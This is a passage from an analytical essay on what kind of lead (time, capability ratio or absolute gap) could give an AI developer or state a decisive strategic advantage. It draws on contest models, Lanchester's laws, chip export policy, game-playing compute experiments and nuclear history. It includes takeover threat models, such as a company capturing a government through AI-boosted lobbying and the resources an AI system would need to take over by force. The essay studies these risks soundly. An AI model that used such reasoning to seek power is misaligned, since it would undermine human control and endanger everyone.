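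Kokotajlo's own third step implies this better model. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year produces 3,000 ideas, as does 3 years at 1,000 a year or 0.3 years at 10,000. If the required time falls in exact proportion to the pace of discovery, the required number of ideas stays the same, so the claim that a certain lead in time is decisive becomes a claim about an absolute gap.

The original argument still fails when leads are counted in ideas, because faster progress doesn't bring the leader any closer to a decisive advantage if most ideas are public. A project that is three years ahead at 100 ideas a year has 300 hoarded ideas, a tenth of the 3,000 it needs. If almost all later progress is public, it will still have about 300 when discovery is ten times faster. Its time lead will have fallen from 3 years to 0.3 and the required lead from 30 years to 3, so it will still have a tenth of what it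 needs. The 2019 post reduced the required lead but kept the actual lead fixed, so faster progress seemed to help the leader.

### Countries and companies

Christiano accepted part of the argument. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same.

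One reason is that a company refusing to sell its inventions gives up income it could spend on chips, energy and other companies' inventions, so competitors that do sell will grow faster. A rich backer could cover the losses for a while, but in an economy growing extremely fast, even a large fortune would become small relative to the economy within a few years. Christiano also expected progress to depend more on computing power and data than on a few brilliant researchers. A project could own more computing power than everyone else combined only if it already accounted for a large share of the world's spending.

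Another participant pointed out that the thirty-year figure comes from large countries, which were not much smaller than the world they would have had to conquer. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to equal it. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can seize power, since Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and ruled it three years later.

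In the hoarded-ideas model, countries also have an advantage over companies, because they make a larger share of the world's discoveries and so depend less on the common pool. But countries find it harder to keep secrets. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. A government might combine a country's size with a company's secrecy by taxing a booming AI economy to fund a single closed project, as Kokotajlo suggested in the discussion. The project's budget would then grow with the economy even if it sold nothing.

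The review also describes how a company could win without being stronger than a state. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, rather than by going to war with it. A lead of a few months over other companies might be enough if officials had no comparable AI to help them notice and resist the attempt.

### The American lead in chips

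The United States once used a time lead as an official target. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the old approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

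New generations of chips appear every few years, so the old target amounted roughly to a number of years. The new target didn't specify a number or a unit. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the government put the new target into practice by setting a fixed limit on the performance of chips that companies could export, which it later lowered. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this approach "freeze-in-place". Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as American chips improve, so the follower stays the same number of years behind. Under a frozen limit, the follower falls another year behind every year unless it can get better chips elsewhere or make them itself.

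In the speech, Sullivan argued for a longer lead because so many other technologies depend on chips, but he did not say that a lead of any particular length would let the United States dominate China.

The policy did not last. In July 2025 the Trump administration let the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip with reduced computing power. In December it announced that it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Chris McGuire, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, judged that this "effectively ends" the pursuit of the largest possible lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change formal in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials would now consider applications to sell such chips case by case instead of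 presuming a refusal, provided that China received no more than half as many of each product as American customers did.

The administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best available, which is again a target in units of time. Such a target may not reflect how much the sales would shorten China's lag. According to McGuire's figures, the H200 was better than any chip that Huawei, China's leading designer, planned to make for at least two years. Huawei would therefore have been at least three and a half years behind the United States at that level of performance, but Chinese developers could reduce their own lag at that level to about 18 months by buying the H200.

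Phillips-Robins and Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make the related criticism that a chip's age relative to the American frontier does not show how much it would add to what China can already make. They would allow exports only of chips that perform no better than widely available Chinese ones, and would also limit the quantity, because a developer with enough older chips may still be able to train competitive models.

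It is unclear how much the new policy has changed China's position. American officials approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records of these approvals, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labeled "Approved, not shipped". CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that restrictions by both governments had left Nvidia expecting no meaningful H200 shipments in the near term.

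The United States tightened its chip controls again on 19 November 2026. A rule that took effect that day requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that, despite the earlier controls, restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. China's actual lag can therefore be much shorter than the rules imply.

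### Months and the pace of progress

Even if a time lead is decisive, the lead required depends on how fast capability is growing. Capability might double once in six months, or six times. Anyone who calls a six-month lead decisive must therefore also say how much progress they expect in those months. This requires a scale for measuring progress, although the view's main attraction was that it seemed not to need one.

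They can avoid the scale only by comparing the lead with how long a particular action would take and how long the rival would need to block it. A one-month lead might be ample for a cyberattack that takes a week, but a one-year lead might be too short for a war that takes three years, even if the leader's weapons were far better at the start.

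## The view that the ratio of capabilities decides

If a contest outlasts the leader's head start, its result depends on how strong the two sides are while they fight. People who think the capability ratio decides start from the idea that power is relative. An army of 10,000 would overwhelm 1,000 soldiers but have almost no chance against 100,000. If Alder and Birch both doubled their output overnight, each could attack with twice as much but would face twice as much defence, so neither would be closer to dominating the other.

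This view also explains why a lead of a few months might matter more when progress is fast, because the same lead then produces a larger ratio of capabilities.

### Tullock's formula

Economists describe such rivalries with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how groups compete for favours from governments. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it as

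p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>2</sub> = (C<sub>1</sub> / C<sub>2</sub>)<sup>m</sup>

where C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the resources the two sides commit and p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are their chances of winning. If the sides can divide the prize, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> can instead be their shares of it. Multiplying both sides' resources by the same number changes nothing, because only their ratio enters the formula.

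The exponent m measures how decisive superiority in resources is. A side with twice the resources has odds of 2<sup>m</sup> to one. If m is 1, the odds are two to one, or a 67 percent chance of winning. If m is 3, they are eight to one, or 89 percent.

| m | Chance of winning with twice the resources | Ratio needed for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 9,801 |
| 1 | 67% | 99 |
| 3 | 89% | 4.6 |
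| 10 | 99.9% | 1.6 |

According to *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011), the contest becomes a lottery in which strength makes no difference as m approaches zero, and the stronger side always wins as m grows without limit. Judging whether a particular ratio is decisive therefore requires an estimate of m.

When m is 1, the formula matches a contest in which each side makes one independent attempt per unit of resources and the side with the best single attempt wins. If Alder makes 200 attempts and Birch makes 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the best, so Alder wins two times in three. This is one possible basis for the formula, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list four ways to derive the family of formulas that includes it.

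A side may also have an advantage that does not come from its resources, such as a defender's knowledge of the terrain. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* allows for this by multiplying one side's odds by a constant. If a defender's position cuts the attacker's odds to a third of what they would otherwise be, an attacker with twice the defender's resources has a 40 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 73 percent chance when m is 3.

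The contest itself can also widen a modest ratio. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) argues that one side will probably end up dominant unless m, the exponent in Tullock's formula, is fairly low, because each success makes the next one easier. Suppose two rivals divide a prize each year by that formula, and each can fight the next year only with its winnings. If m is 3, a ratio of 2 grows to 8 after one year and 512 after two. If m is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.4 and then to 1.2.

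### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a theory of how armies wear each other down. It contains two laws, one for hand-to-hand fighting and one for fighting with guns.

In hand-to-hand fighting, a battle is a series of duels. If the soldiers on both sides are equally good, the two armies lose the same number on average. Writing A<sub>0</sub> and B<sub>0</sub> for the armies' starting sizes and A and B for their sizes at some later moment,

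A<sub>0</sub> − A = B<sub>0</sub> − B

This is the *linear law*. If an army of 1,000 fights an army of 800 until the smaller one is destroyed, it has 200 soldiers left. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* points out that an army twice the size of its enemy loses half its strength in winning.

With guns, every soldier can fire at once, so the rate at which an army loses soldiers is proportional to the size of the enemy's army. If each of A's soldiers puts a enemies out of action per day, and each of B's puts out b, then

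dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB, and adding up both sides over the battle gives

a(A<sub>0</sub>² − A²) = b(B<sub>0</sub>² − B²)

This is the *square law*. Army A wins if aA<sub>0</sub>² is larger than bB<sub>0</sub>², or equivalently if the ratio of A's initial size to B's exceeds √(b/a). Watkins derives the same threshold more briefly by asking when both armies would lose the same proportion of their soldiers per day.

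When the soldiers are equally effective, the larger army wins and the number it has left is

survivors = √(A<sub>0</sub>² − B<sub>0</sub>²)

An army of 1,000 that defeats 800 therefore has 600 left, three times as many as under the linear law. The ratio of the armies' sizes determines who wins, while the number of survivors depends on the difference of their squares. If 10,000 soldiers fight 8,000, the winner again keeps 60 percent of its army, which is now 6,000 soldiers.

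Under the square law, numbers matter more than quality. A side outnumbered four to one needs soldiers sixteen times as effective to match its enemy, because extra soldiers add firepower and spread the enemy's fire more thinly. The square law assumes that each soldier aims at a particular target. If both armies fire blindly into an area, a larger army also gives the enemy more to hit, and the linear law applies instead. It is not obvious which law would fit a conflict between AI systems. A thousand copies of a system attacking one network might all work on the network's weakest point, or each might be held up by a separate defence. Horwood, MacKay and Price find that records of air campaigns do not follow the square law, even though Lanchester had aircraft in mind.

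The simple laws also leave out production during the war. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, adds a steady flow of new weapons to each side and applies the model to the Pacific War between Japan and the United States. If both sides' weapons are equally good and each destroys a fraction θ of an enemy weapon per month, a side's strength is

strength = initial weapons + monthly production / θ

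Suppose θ is 0.1. A leader that starts with 1,000 weapons and builds 20 a month has a strength of 1,200. A follower that starts with 800 and builds 50 a month has a strength of 1,300. The leader is ahead for the first eleven months, but has nothing left after two years. Comparing only the initial forces would predict the wrong winner.

Lanchester's laws are deterministic, so Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of Tullock's formula as m becomes very large, where the stronger side is certain to win.

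### Experiments with board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how an advantage in computing power translates into victories in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules, and a larger board makes it harder.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The networks differed in size and length of training, and Jones saved 2,800 versions of them during training. These versions played each other 1,024 times per pair, about 700 million games in all. Jones converted the results into Elo ratings and looked for the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute.

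Below a certain amount of compute, the programs played no better than at random. Above it, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points until the programs played perfectly. Between those limits, a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same result would follow if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. This is again a model of independent attempts, and Jones suggested that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute. But Jones called the similarity "serendipity" on the evidence so far and wanted to see whether it held in other games.

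Later experiments found the same kind of relationship, but usually a weaker one. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, the odds of winning equaled the compute ratio raised to the power of 0.55, as in Tullock's formula. They calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data and could not explain the difference. It might come from the games, or from how the networks were scaled, since Jones made them both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

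In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) rated programs that played two single-player video games. They had each pair of programs play the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax.

| Contest | Elo points per tenfold compute | Implied m | Chance of winning with twice the compute |
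|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Independent attempts | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |

The relationship does not hold everywhere. When Zheng and colleagues used 100 times as much compute as in the runs they had used to fit the trend, both programs finished about 80 points below the prediction. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single law covers all such tasks. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in Checkers and Oware, larger networks played better only up to a certain size, then played worse. The networks past that size had become better at late-game positions but worse at the more important early ones.

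Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, proved that the random-number picture is exact for independent attempts that use equal computing power. The best of n attempts is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(n/k) Elo points above the best of k, whatever the task. They then tested four AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on fourteen open-ended problems, mostly in programming and research, with up to 100 million tokens (units of text that a language model processes) per session. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they learned from their earlier attempts. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400. The value of a twofold advantage in computing power therefore depended on how much the agent had already used.

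### Equal ratios and equal steps

In most of these experiments, skill rises with the logarithm of compute:

skill = constant + s × log<sub>10</sub>(compute)

The leader's advantage in skill is then s × log<sub>10</sub>(ratio), so equal ratios of compute give equal advantages. In Connect Four, where s is about 220, a player with ten times the compute is 220 points ahead, whether the two players have 10 units and 1 or 10,000 and 1,000. A fixed difference in compute gives a smaller advantage as both players' compute grows. A ten-unit lead gives 66 points at 20 against 10, but only about one point at 1,010 against 1,000.

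This is one of the best reasons to compare AI developers by the ratio of their computing power. It may also apply outside games, since Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that the general capability scale built by Ho and colleagues is also roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. But the advantage that a given ratio gives can be small. With the exponents from the games, even a player with the ninefold American lead in computing power that Parrack describes would win only 77 percent of the time in Connect Four and 94 percent in Hex.

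### Coalitions

The ratio between the leader and its nearest rival can mislead, because domination means prevailing over everyone. A leader twice as strong as each of three rivals is only two-thirds as strong as the three combined. It would have to be more than three times as strong as each to outweigh them together.

Whether the rivals unite matters more when superiority is more decisive. Hirshleifer gives the version of Tullock's formula for any number of players, in which each player's chance is its own C<sup>m</sup> divided by the sum of everyone's. For a leader with 2 units of strength and three rivals with 1 each, the leader's chances are:

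| | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rival fights for itself | 40% | 73% |
| The three rivals unite | 40% | 23% |

Lanchester's square law makes the difference starker. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) gives the example of an army of 500 that would be evenly matched with another army of 500 but comfortably beat two separate armies of 250. By the same law, a leader with 2,000 soldiers could defeat three armies of 1,000 one after another and have 1,000 soldiers left. If the three armies fought together, they would destroy the leader's army and have about 2,236 soldiers left.

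Three rivals that are each 80 percent as strong as the leader have 2.4 times its strength combined. This arithmetic supports the view, which Kokotajlo set out to criticize in 2019, that coalitions of slightly weaker projects hold back the leader.

With faster progress, the leader could defeat such a coalition. If capabilities double in less than about 3.8 months, a steady six-month lead makes the leader more than three times as capable as each rival, and so stronger than all three together.

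The coalition may also be weaker than the sum of its members. Adding up their strengths makes sense for soldiers, chips or independent attempts at a problem, but less so for knowledge, because three followers who have all made the same discoveries do not know three times as much as one. Three average chess players consulting each other would probably still lose to a world champion. Allies also have to trust each other. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, lists allies' commitments to each other among the factors that shape alliances. A follower might prefer to leave the resisting to others, or accept an offer from the leader. If the leader can act within days, the followers may not have time to form an alliance.

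### More than half of world output

A leader is stronger than everyone else combined only if it has more than half of the total resources. In a comment on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader used this to set an upper bound on the advantage an AI system would need. A system that controlled resources equal to more than half of world output could probably take over by direct military force, without any unproven technology of persuasion or special weakness in human society. If such shortcuts exist, a much smaller advantage might be enough, so the true requirement should be below half.

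The bound is useful because it requires few assumptions about technology, but it is not fully reliable. If the leader has 51 percent of the world's resources, its ratio to everyone else combined is only 1.04, which gives it a 53 percent chance of winning if m is 3. Under the square law, it would be certain to win but would lose almost three-quarters of its forces. With 75 percent of the world's resources, the ratio is 3, and the chance of winning with the same m is 96 percent. The bound also assumes that the leader can turn its output into weapons before the others respond.

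Very few actors produce close to half of world output. One that produced a tenth would have to grow ninefold relative to everyone else to reach half, which takes slightly more than three extra doublings. Kokotajlo was more interested in the shortcuts, and suggested listing the skills that could let a faction win and finding a separate measure for each.

### Objections

The most technical objection is that a ratio depends on where the scale's zero lies, and Elo ratings have no natural zero. Jones set zero at perfect play, while Zheng and colleagues set it at random play.

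A defender of the ratio view can reply that the contest itself supplies a meaningful ratio. If Alder beats Birch two times in three, its odds are two to one, and it is twice as strong in the only sense Tullock's formula needs when m is 1. Resources such as chips and soldiers also have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful too. But measuring strength by results requires many contests, and a war can't be repeated. It also requires that strength be a single quantity. In rock-paper-scissors, as Jones notes, ratings are useless because each move beats one of the others and loses to the other. Tullock's formula also implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, which is one reason Hirshleifer proposed an alternative based on differences.

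A more serious problem is that the ratio of two sides' inputs can differ from the ratio of their power. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyses two nations that each choose how much to spend fighting over a prize, with m equal to 1. If a rich nation has 1,000 units of resources, a poor one has 25, and the prize is worth 100, each does best by spending 25, because each further unit adds less than one unit to its expected winnings. The rich nation therefore has only an even chance of winning, despite having forty times the resources. *Economics of Conflict* notes a related result, that a party's share can fall as it becomes more productive.

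This paradox weakens as the stakes rise. If the prize is worth 2,500, the rich nation spends 225 against the poor one's 25 and wins 90 percent of the time. If it is worth 50,000, both spend everything they have, and the rich nation wins 98 percent of the time. World domination is about as large a prize as possible, so a rich actor that sought it, or feared that a rival would get it, would have little reason to hold back. The ratio of resources is therefore a better guide to the outcome of a struggle for survival than to that of a border dispute, though it doesn't measure how well each side uses what it spends.

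Finally, a large ratio between two weak actors may not be decisive. If Alder completed two research tasks a day and Birch completed one, Alder would be twice as capable but could not threaten Birch, let alone the world. Similarly, in Jones's experiments, extra compute gave a program no advantage when both programs played no better than at random or both played perfectly. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the upper limit with chess. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a machine with a million times as much computing power has no further advantage against human players.

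One reply is that a decisive strategic advantage requires a large ratio against the whole world, not just against Birch. Alder's two tasks a day are twice Birch's output but a negligible fraction of what the rest of the world can do. Harder contests also leave more room for ratios to matter. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute Jones's programs needed to improve on random play by four, and the compute they needed for perfect play by seven. War and politics are far more complicated than Hex, so even very capable systems may be a long way from the point where further improvement is useless.

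However, some of the work of taking over the world, such as holding territory, does not shrink when the enemy is weak. Under the square law, an army of 10 that defeats 8 keeps 60 percent of its soldiers, as does an army of 100,000 that defeats 80,000. But the first army has only 6 soldiers left to hold the territory it has won, while the second has 60,000.

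## The view that an absolute gap or an absolute level decides

Many steps towards domination, like holding territory, need a fixed amount of work. Success at these steps depends on how much capability the leader has left after dealing with the follower, which is a difference and not a ratio.

A related view is that all that matters is whether the leader can do something its rival cannot yet block, such as disarming that rival, and that the gap and the ratio don't matter in themselves.

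### Hirshleifer's difference formula

In the 1989 paper that discusses Tullock's formula, Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which each side's chance of winning depends on the gap between their resources:

p<sub>1</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)])

Here k measures how much each extra unit of resources matters. The table compares the two formulas with k = 0.04 and, in Tullock's formula, an exponent of m = 1.

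| Leader | Follower | Gap | Ratio | Leader's chance, difference formula | Leader's chance, Tullock's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 98% | 67% |
| 210 | 200 | 10 | 1.05 | 60% | 51% |

Under the difference formula, the leader's odds of winning are e raised to the power of k times the gap. When k is 0.04, every 25 units added to the gap multiply the odds by about 2.7, and the leader needs to be about 115 units ahead for a 99 percent chance of winning, whether the follower has 10 units or 10,000.

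Elo ratings use the same formula, with a k of about 0.0058 per point. Tullock's formula also has this form if C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the logarithms of the two sides' resources and k equals m.

Hirshleifer also extended the difference formula to any number of players, and in large contests it makes alliances matter a great deal. A leader with 200 units that faces three rivals with 100 each has a 95 percent chance of winning if every rival fights for itself. If the three combine their resources, the leader's chance falls to 2 percent. Under Tullock's formula with m equal to 1, the leader's chance would be 40 percent in both cases.

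### Reasons for using differences

Hirshleifer thought that ratios would decide a battle under ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. In real conflicts, the losing side can hide in refuges, both sides lack information, and the winner gets tired or distracted. The loser may then keep something even if it does not fight, which Tullock's formula rules out. Under the difference formula with k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing keeps 40 percent of the prize against an opponent that commits 10 units and about 2 percent against one that commits 100.

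His other reason was that, in war, a side gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The difference formula fits this because an extra unit always adds most when the sides are equal. Under Tullock's formula, an extra unit adds most while a side is still behind, at about 79 units if the enemy has 100 and m is 3.

These reasons explain why losers keep something and why near-equality is so tense, but they don't show that a given gap has the same effect in contests of every size. With k fixed at 0.04, an army of 1,000,010 would have a 60 percent chance of beating an army of 1,000,000, the same chance 20 soldiers would have against 10, which is hard to believe. A defender of the formula could answer that k is smaller in larger contests. But if k is inversely proportional to the total size of the two armies, the chance of winning depends only on their ratio,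 and the difference formula is no longer an alternative to the view that ratios decide.

The size of a gap also depends on the unit of measurement, so anyone who says that a gap of 100 tasks a day is decisive needs an estimate of k for that kind of task and conflict.

### Peace and surrender

The difference formula also changes how much each side will choose to spend. Hirshleifer found that mutual peace, with both sides spending nothing, can be an equilibrium under this formula but never under Tullock's. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own spending alone.

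Suppose two sides are sharing a prize equally without fighting. Under Tullock's formula, either side could take the whole prize by spending the smallest possible amount, so one of them will. Under the difference formula with k at 0.04, the first unit of spending adds only one percentage point to a side's share. If the prize is worth 100, that point is worth 1, the same as the unit cost, so neither side gains by arming and each keeps 50. If Tullock's formula applied instead, with m equal to 1, each side would spend 25 on the contest and end up with a net gain of 25.

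Peace becomes harder to sustain as the prize grows. If the prize were worth 10,000, the first unit spent would bring in 100 units. The difference formula therefore gives no more reason than Tullock's to expect restraint in a struggle for world domination.

One-sided surrender is also possible. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04, the first side values the prize at 400 and the second values it at 100. The first spends 65.8 and the second spends nothing. The first gets 93.3 percent of the prize, for a net gain of 307.4, and the second gets 6.7 percent, which it values at 6.7. If the second side matched its opponent's spending, it would spend 65.8 to get half the prize, which it values at 50. Under Tullock's formula with m equal to 1, the second side would instead spend 16 and win 20 percent of the prize, for a net gain of 4. It gains more by surrendering under Hirshleifer's formula because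 a side that spends nothing still keeps a share of the prize, whereas under Tullock's it would get nothing.

This result suggests that a leader might gain control without winning a war. However, the second side in the example surrenders because it values the prize less, not because it is weaker. Hirshleifer mentions that unequal effectiveness or unequal costs could also create an imbalance, but works through only unequal valuations. When the two sides value the prize about equally, neither surrenders outright. A country facing the loss of its independence would probably value the prize at least as highly as the leader does. It would also have less reason to submit if it expected the victor to find and take everything, as a leader with cheap automated surveillance might do.

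### From levels to windows

If the leader needs to reach a certain level to act, and the follower needs to reach a certain level to block the action, the leader has a window of time between the two dates. Suppose both sides follow the same exponential path, as Alder and Birch do. Then

window = time lead + doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(blocking level / action level)

Alder now completes 200 tasks a day, Birch completes 100, and both rates double every six months. Suppose Alder could disable Birch's computer networks once it completed 800 tasks a day, a level it will reach in twelve months.

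| Output Birch needs to block the attack | When Birch reaches it | Alder's window |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks a day | Month 6 | None |
| 400 tasks a day | Month 12 | None |
| 800 tasks a day | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 1,600 tasks a day | Month 24 | 12 months |

Alder has the same time lead, ratio and gap in every row, but the period in which Birch cannot stop it ranges from nothing to a year, depending on whether attack or defence is harder. If both companies doubled their capability every month and Alder were still twice as capable, each period would be a sixth as long and might be too short for Alder to use.

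The calculation assumes a fixed blocking level, but the level may rise as the leader improves its attack. If Birch can block Alder only while it has at least half of Alder's current output, the ratio of their outputs decides the outcome. Assuming a fixed level makes sense only where further improvements to the attack stop helping, as they would against software with no flaws left to exploit.

The follower may also be able to block the leader with nuclear missiles, even if its AI developers are far behind. Comparing the two countries' AI systems would not show whether the follower could use those missiles to deter an attack.

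### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, more than four years before the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. During that time, the ratio of American to Soviet bombs was infinite. If a long time lead or a high ratio were enough for a decisive advantage, the United States should have had one.

The absolute numbers were much less impressive. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 American bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Bombers had to carry all of them, and the slow B-29 and B-36 would have had to get past the new jet fighters of the late 1940s. Each bomb yielded roughly 20 kilotons, enough to ruin much of a city but far less than later weapons. A hundred such bombs, some of which would not have reached their targets, might not have stopped a country the size of the Soviet Union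 from fighting on and occupying western Europe.

The United States soon acquired much more destructive power, but by then it had lost its nuclear monopoly. Vaynman and Williams (2005), in a Carnegie Endowment article, put hydrogen bombs at roughly 1,000 times the power of the earlier weapons, and both countries had developed them by 1953. The American stockpile passed 2,000 warheads in 1954, when the Soviet Union had about 150. The United States may therefore have reached the level needed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly only after the Soviet Union could do terrible damage in return, at least to America's allies in Europe.

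The monopoly is better evidence against time leads and ratios than for any particular threshold, because the United States never tested how much the monopoly could achieve. It is also an imperfect guide to AI. The United States needed years to turn its invention into a large stockpile, while a developer can copy a finished AI system as soon as it has the chips to run the copies. The time between a developer's first capable system and its ten-thousandth could therefore be very short. Those copies would still need factories, weapons or other people's machines to affect the physical world, so some of the delays of the 1940s would return.

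### Warheads from 1949 to 1975

The nuclear arms race that followed is one of the few real contests in which all the measures can be calculated from yearly figures. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, reproduces counts by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who have long tracked nuclear arsenals for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The last two columns of the table give the backward-looking and forward-looking lags, estimated by linear interpolation between the yearly figures.

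| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Gap | Ratio | Years since the US had the Soviet number | Years until the Soviet Union had the US number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 234 | 235 | 4 | 6 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 364 | 74 | 5 | 6 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 2,857 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 18,829 | 13 | 7 | 16 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 25,853 | 5.2 | 8 | 16 |
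| 1970 | 26,662 | 11,643 | 15,019 | 2.3 | 12 | 8 |
| 1975 | 27,826 | 19,055 | 8,771 | 1.5 | 15 | 4 |

Between 1955 and 1965 the gap between the American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles grew about ninefold, while the ratio between them fell by two-thirds. American officials would have concluded that their country was pulling away or that the Soviet Union was catching up, depending on which measure they used. The ratio did rise for part of that period, from about 10 in 1957 to about 15 in 1959, when the American stockpile was growing fastest.

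After 1965 the gap and the ratio both fell, but the two lags moved in opposite directions. The backward-looking lag rose from eight years to fifteen because the American stockpile had stopped growing. In 1975 the Soviet Union had as many warheads as the United States had in late 1959, so by this measure it looked further behind than ever. But it needed only four more years to reach the American total of 1975, and by 1978 it had overtaken the actual American stockpile.

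The American figures are fairly reliable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* (2024) gives an official peak of 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967, compared with 31,233 for that year in the list. The Soviet figures are less certain. Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) bases its Russian total on officials' statements and American assessments, because Russia has released very little information about its stockpile.

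Warhead counts are also only a rough measure of nuclear power. According to Gartner, just 7,000 of the 20,434 American warheads in 1960 were active strategic weapons. The counts also leave out explosive power, accuracy, range and how many weapons would survive an attack.

None of the columns is a good guide to who could have dominated whom, because none shows how many warheads would have survived an attack. An attacker had to destroy five warheads to have a good chance of eliminating the Soviet arsenal of 1950. It would have had to destroy 99.94 percent of the 1960 arsenal, and 99.995 percent of the 1975 arsenal, to leave fewer than one warhead on average. The American lead in warheads was more than fifty times larger in 1960 than in 1950, but a disarming attack was probably much harder in 1960.

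### Superiority when both sides can retaliate

According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, developed by the political scientist Robert Jervis among others, the balance of forces stops mattering once each side can absorb an attack and still destroy the other. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarizes the theory's prediction that the balance does not affect important political outcomes such as deterrence, and that a rational state therefore has no reason to care who has more weapons. On this theory, a follower that has reached the threshold of secure retaliation can ignore the leader's remaining advantage in numbers.

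The threshold may be low. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris estimated that China had about 250 warheads and the United States about 4,650 in its military stockpile. They still judged that China and the other smaller nuclear powers, with the possible exception of North Korea, had enough warheads and ways of delivering them to inflict enormous destruction.

Governments have acted as if the nuclear balance mattered. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies in which states kept trying to offset their rivals' advantages and make their rivals' weapons easier to destroy. Leaders may have been wrong about the value of superiority, or they may have doubted that retaliation was as secure as the theory assumes.

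Two studies published in the same journal issue in January 2013 tested whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one gives in. A state with nuclear superiority should suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk and hold out for longer. Across 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises, Kroenig found that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to prevail.

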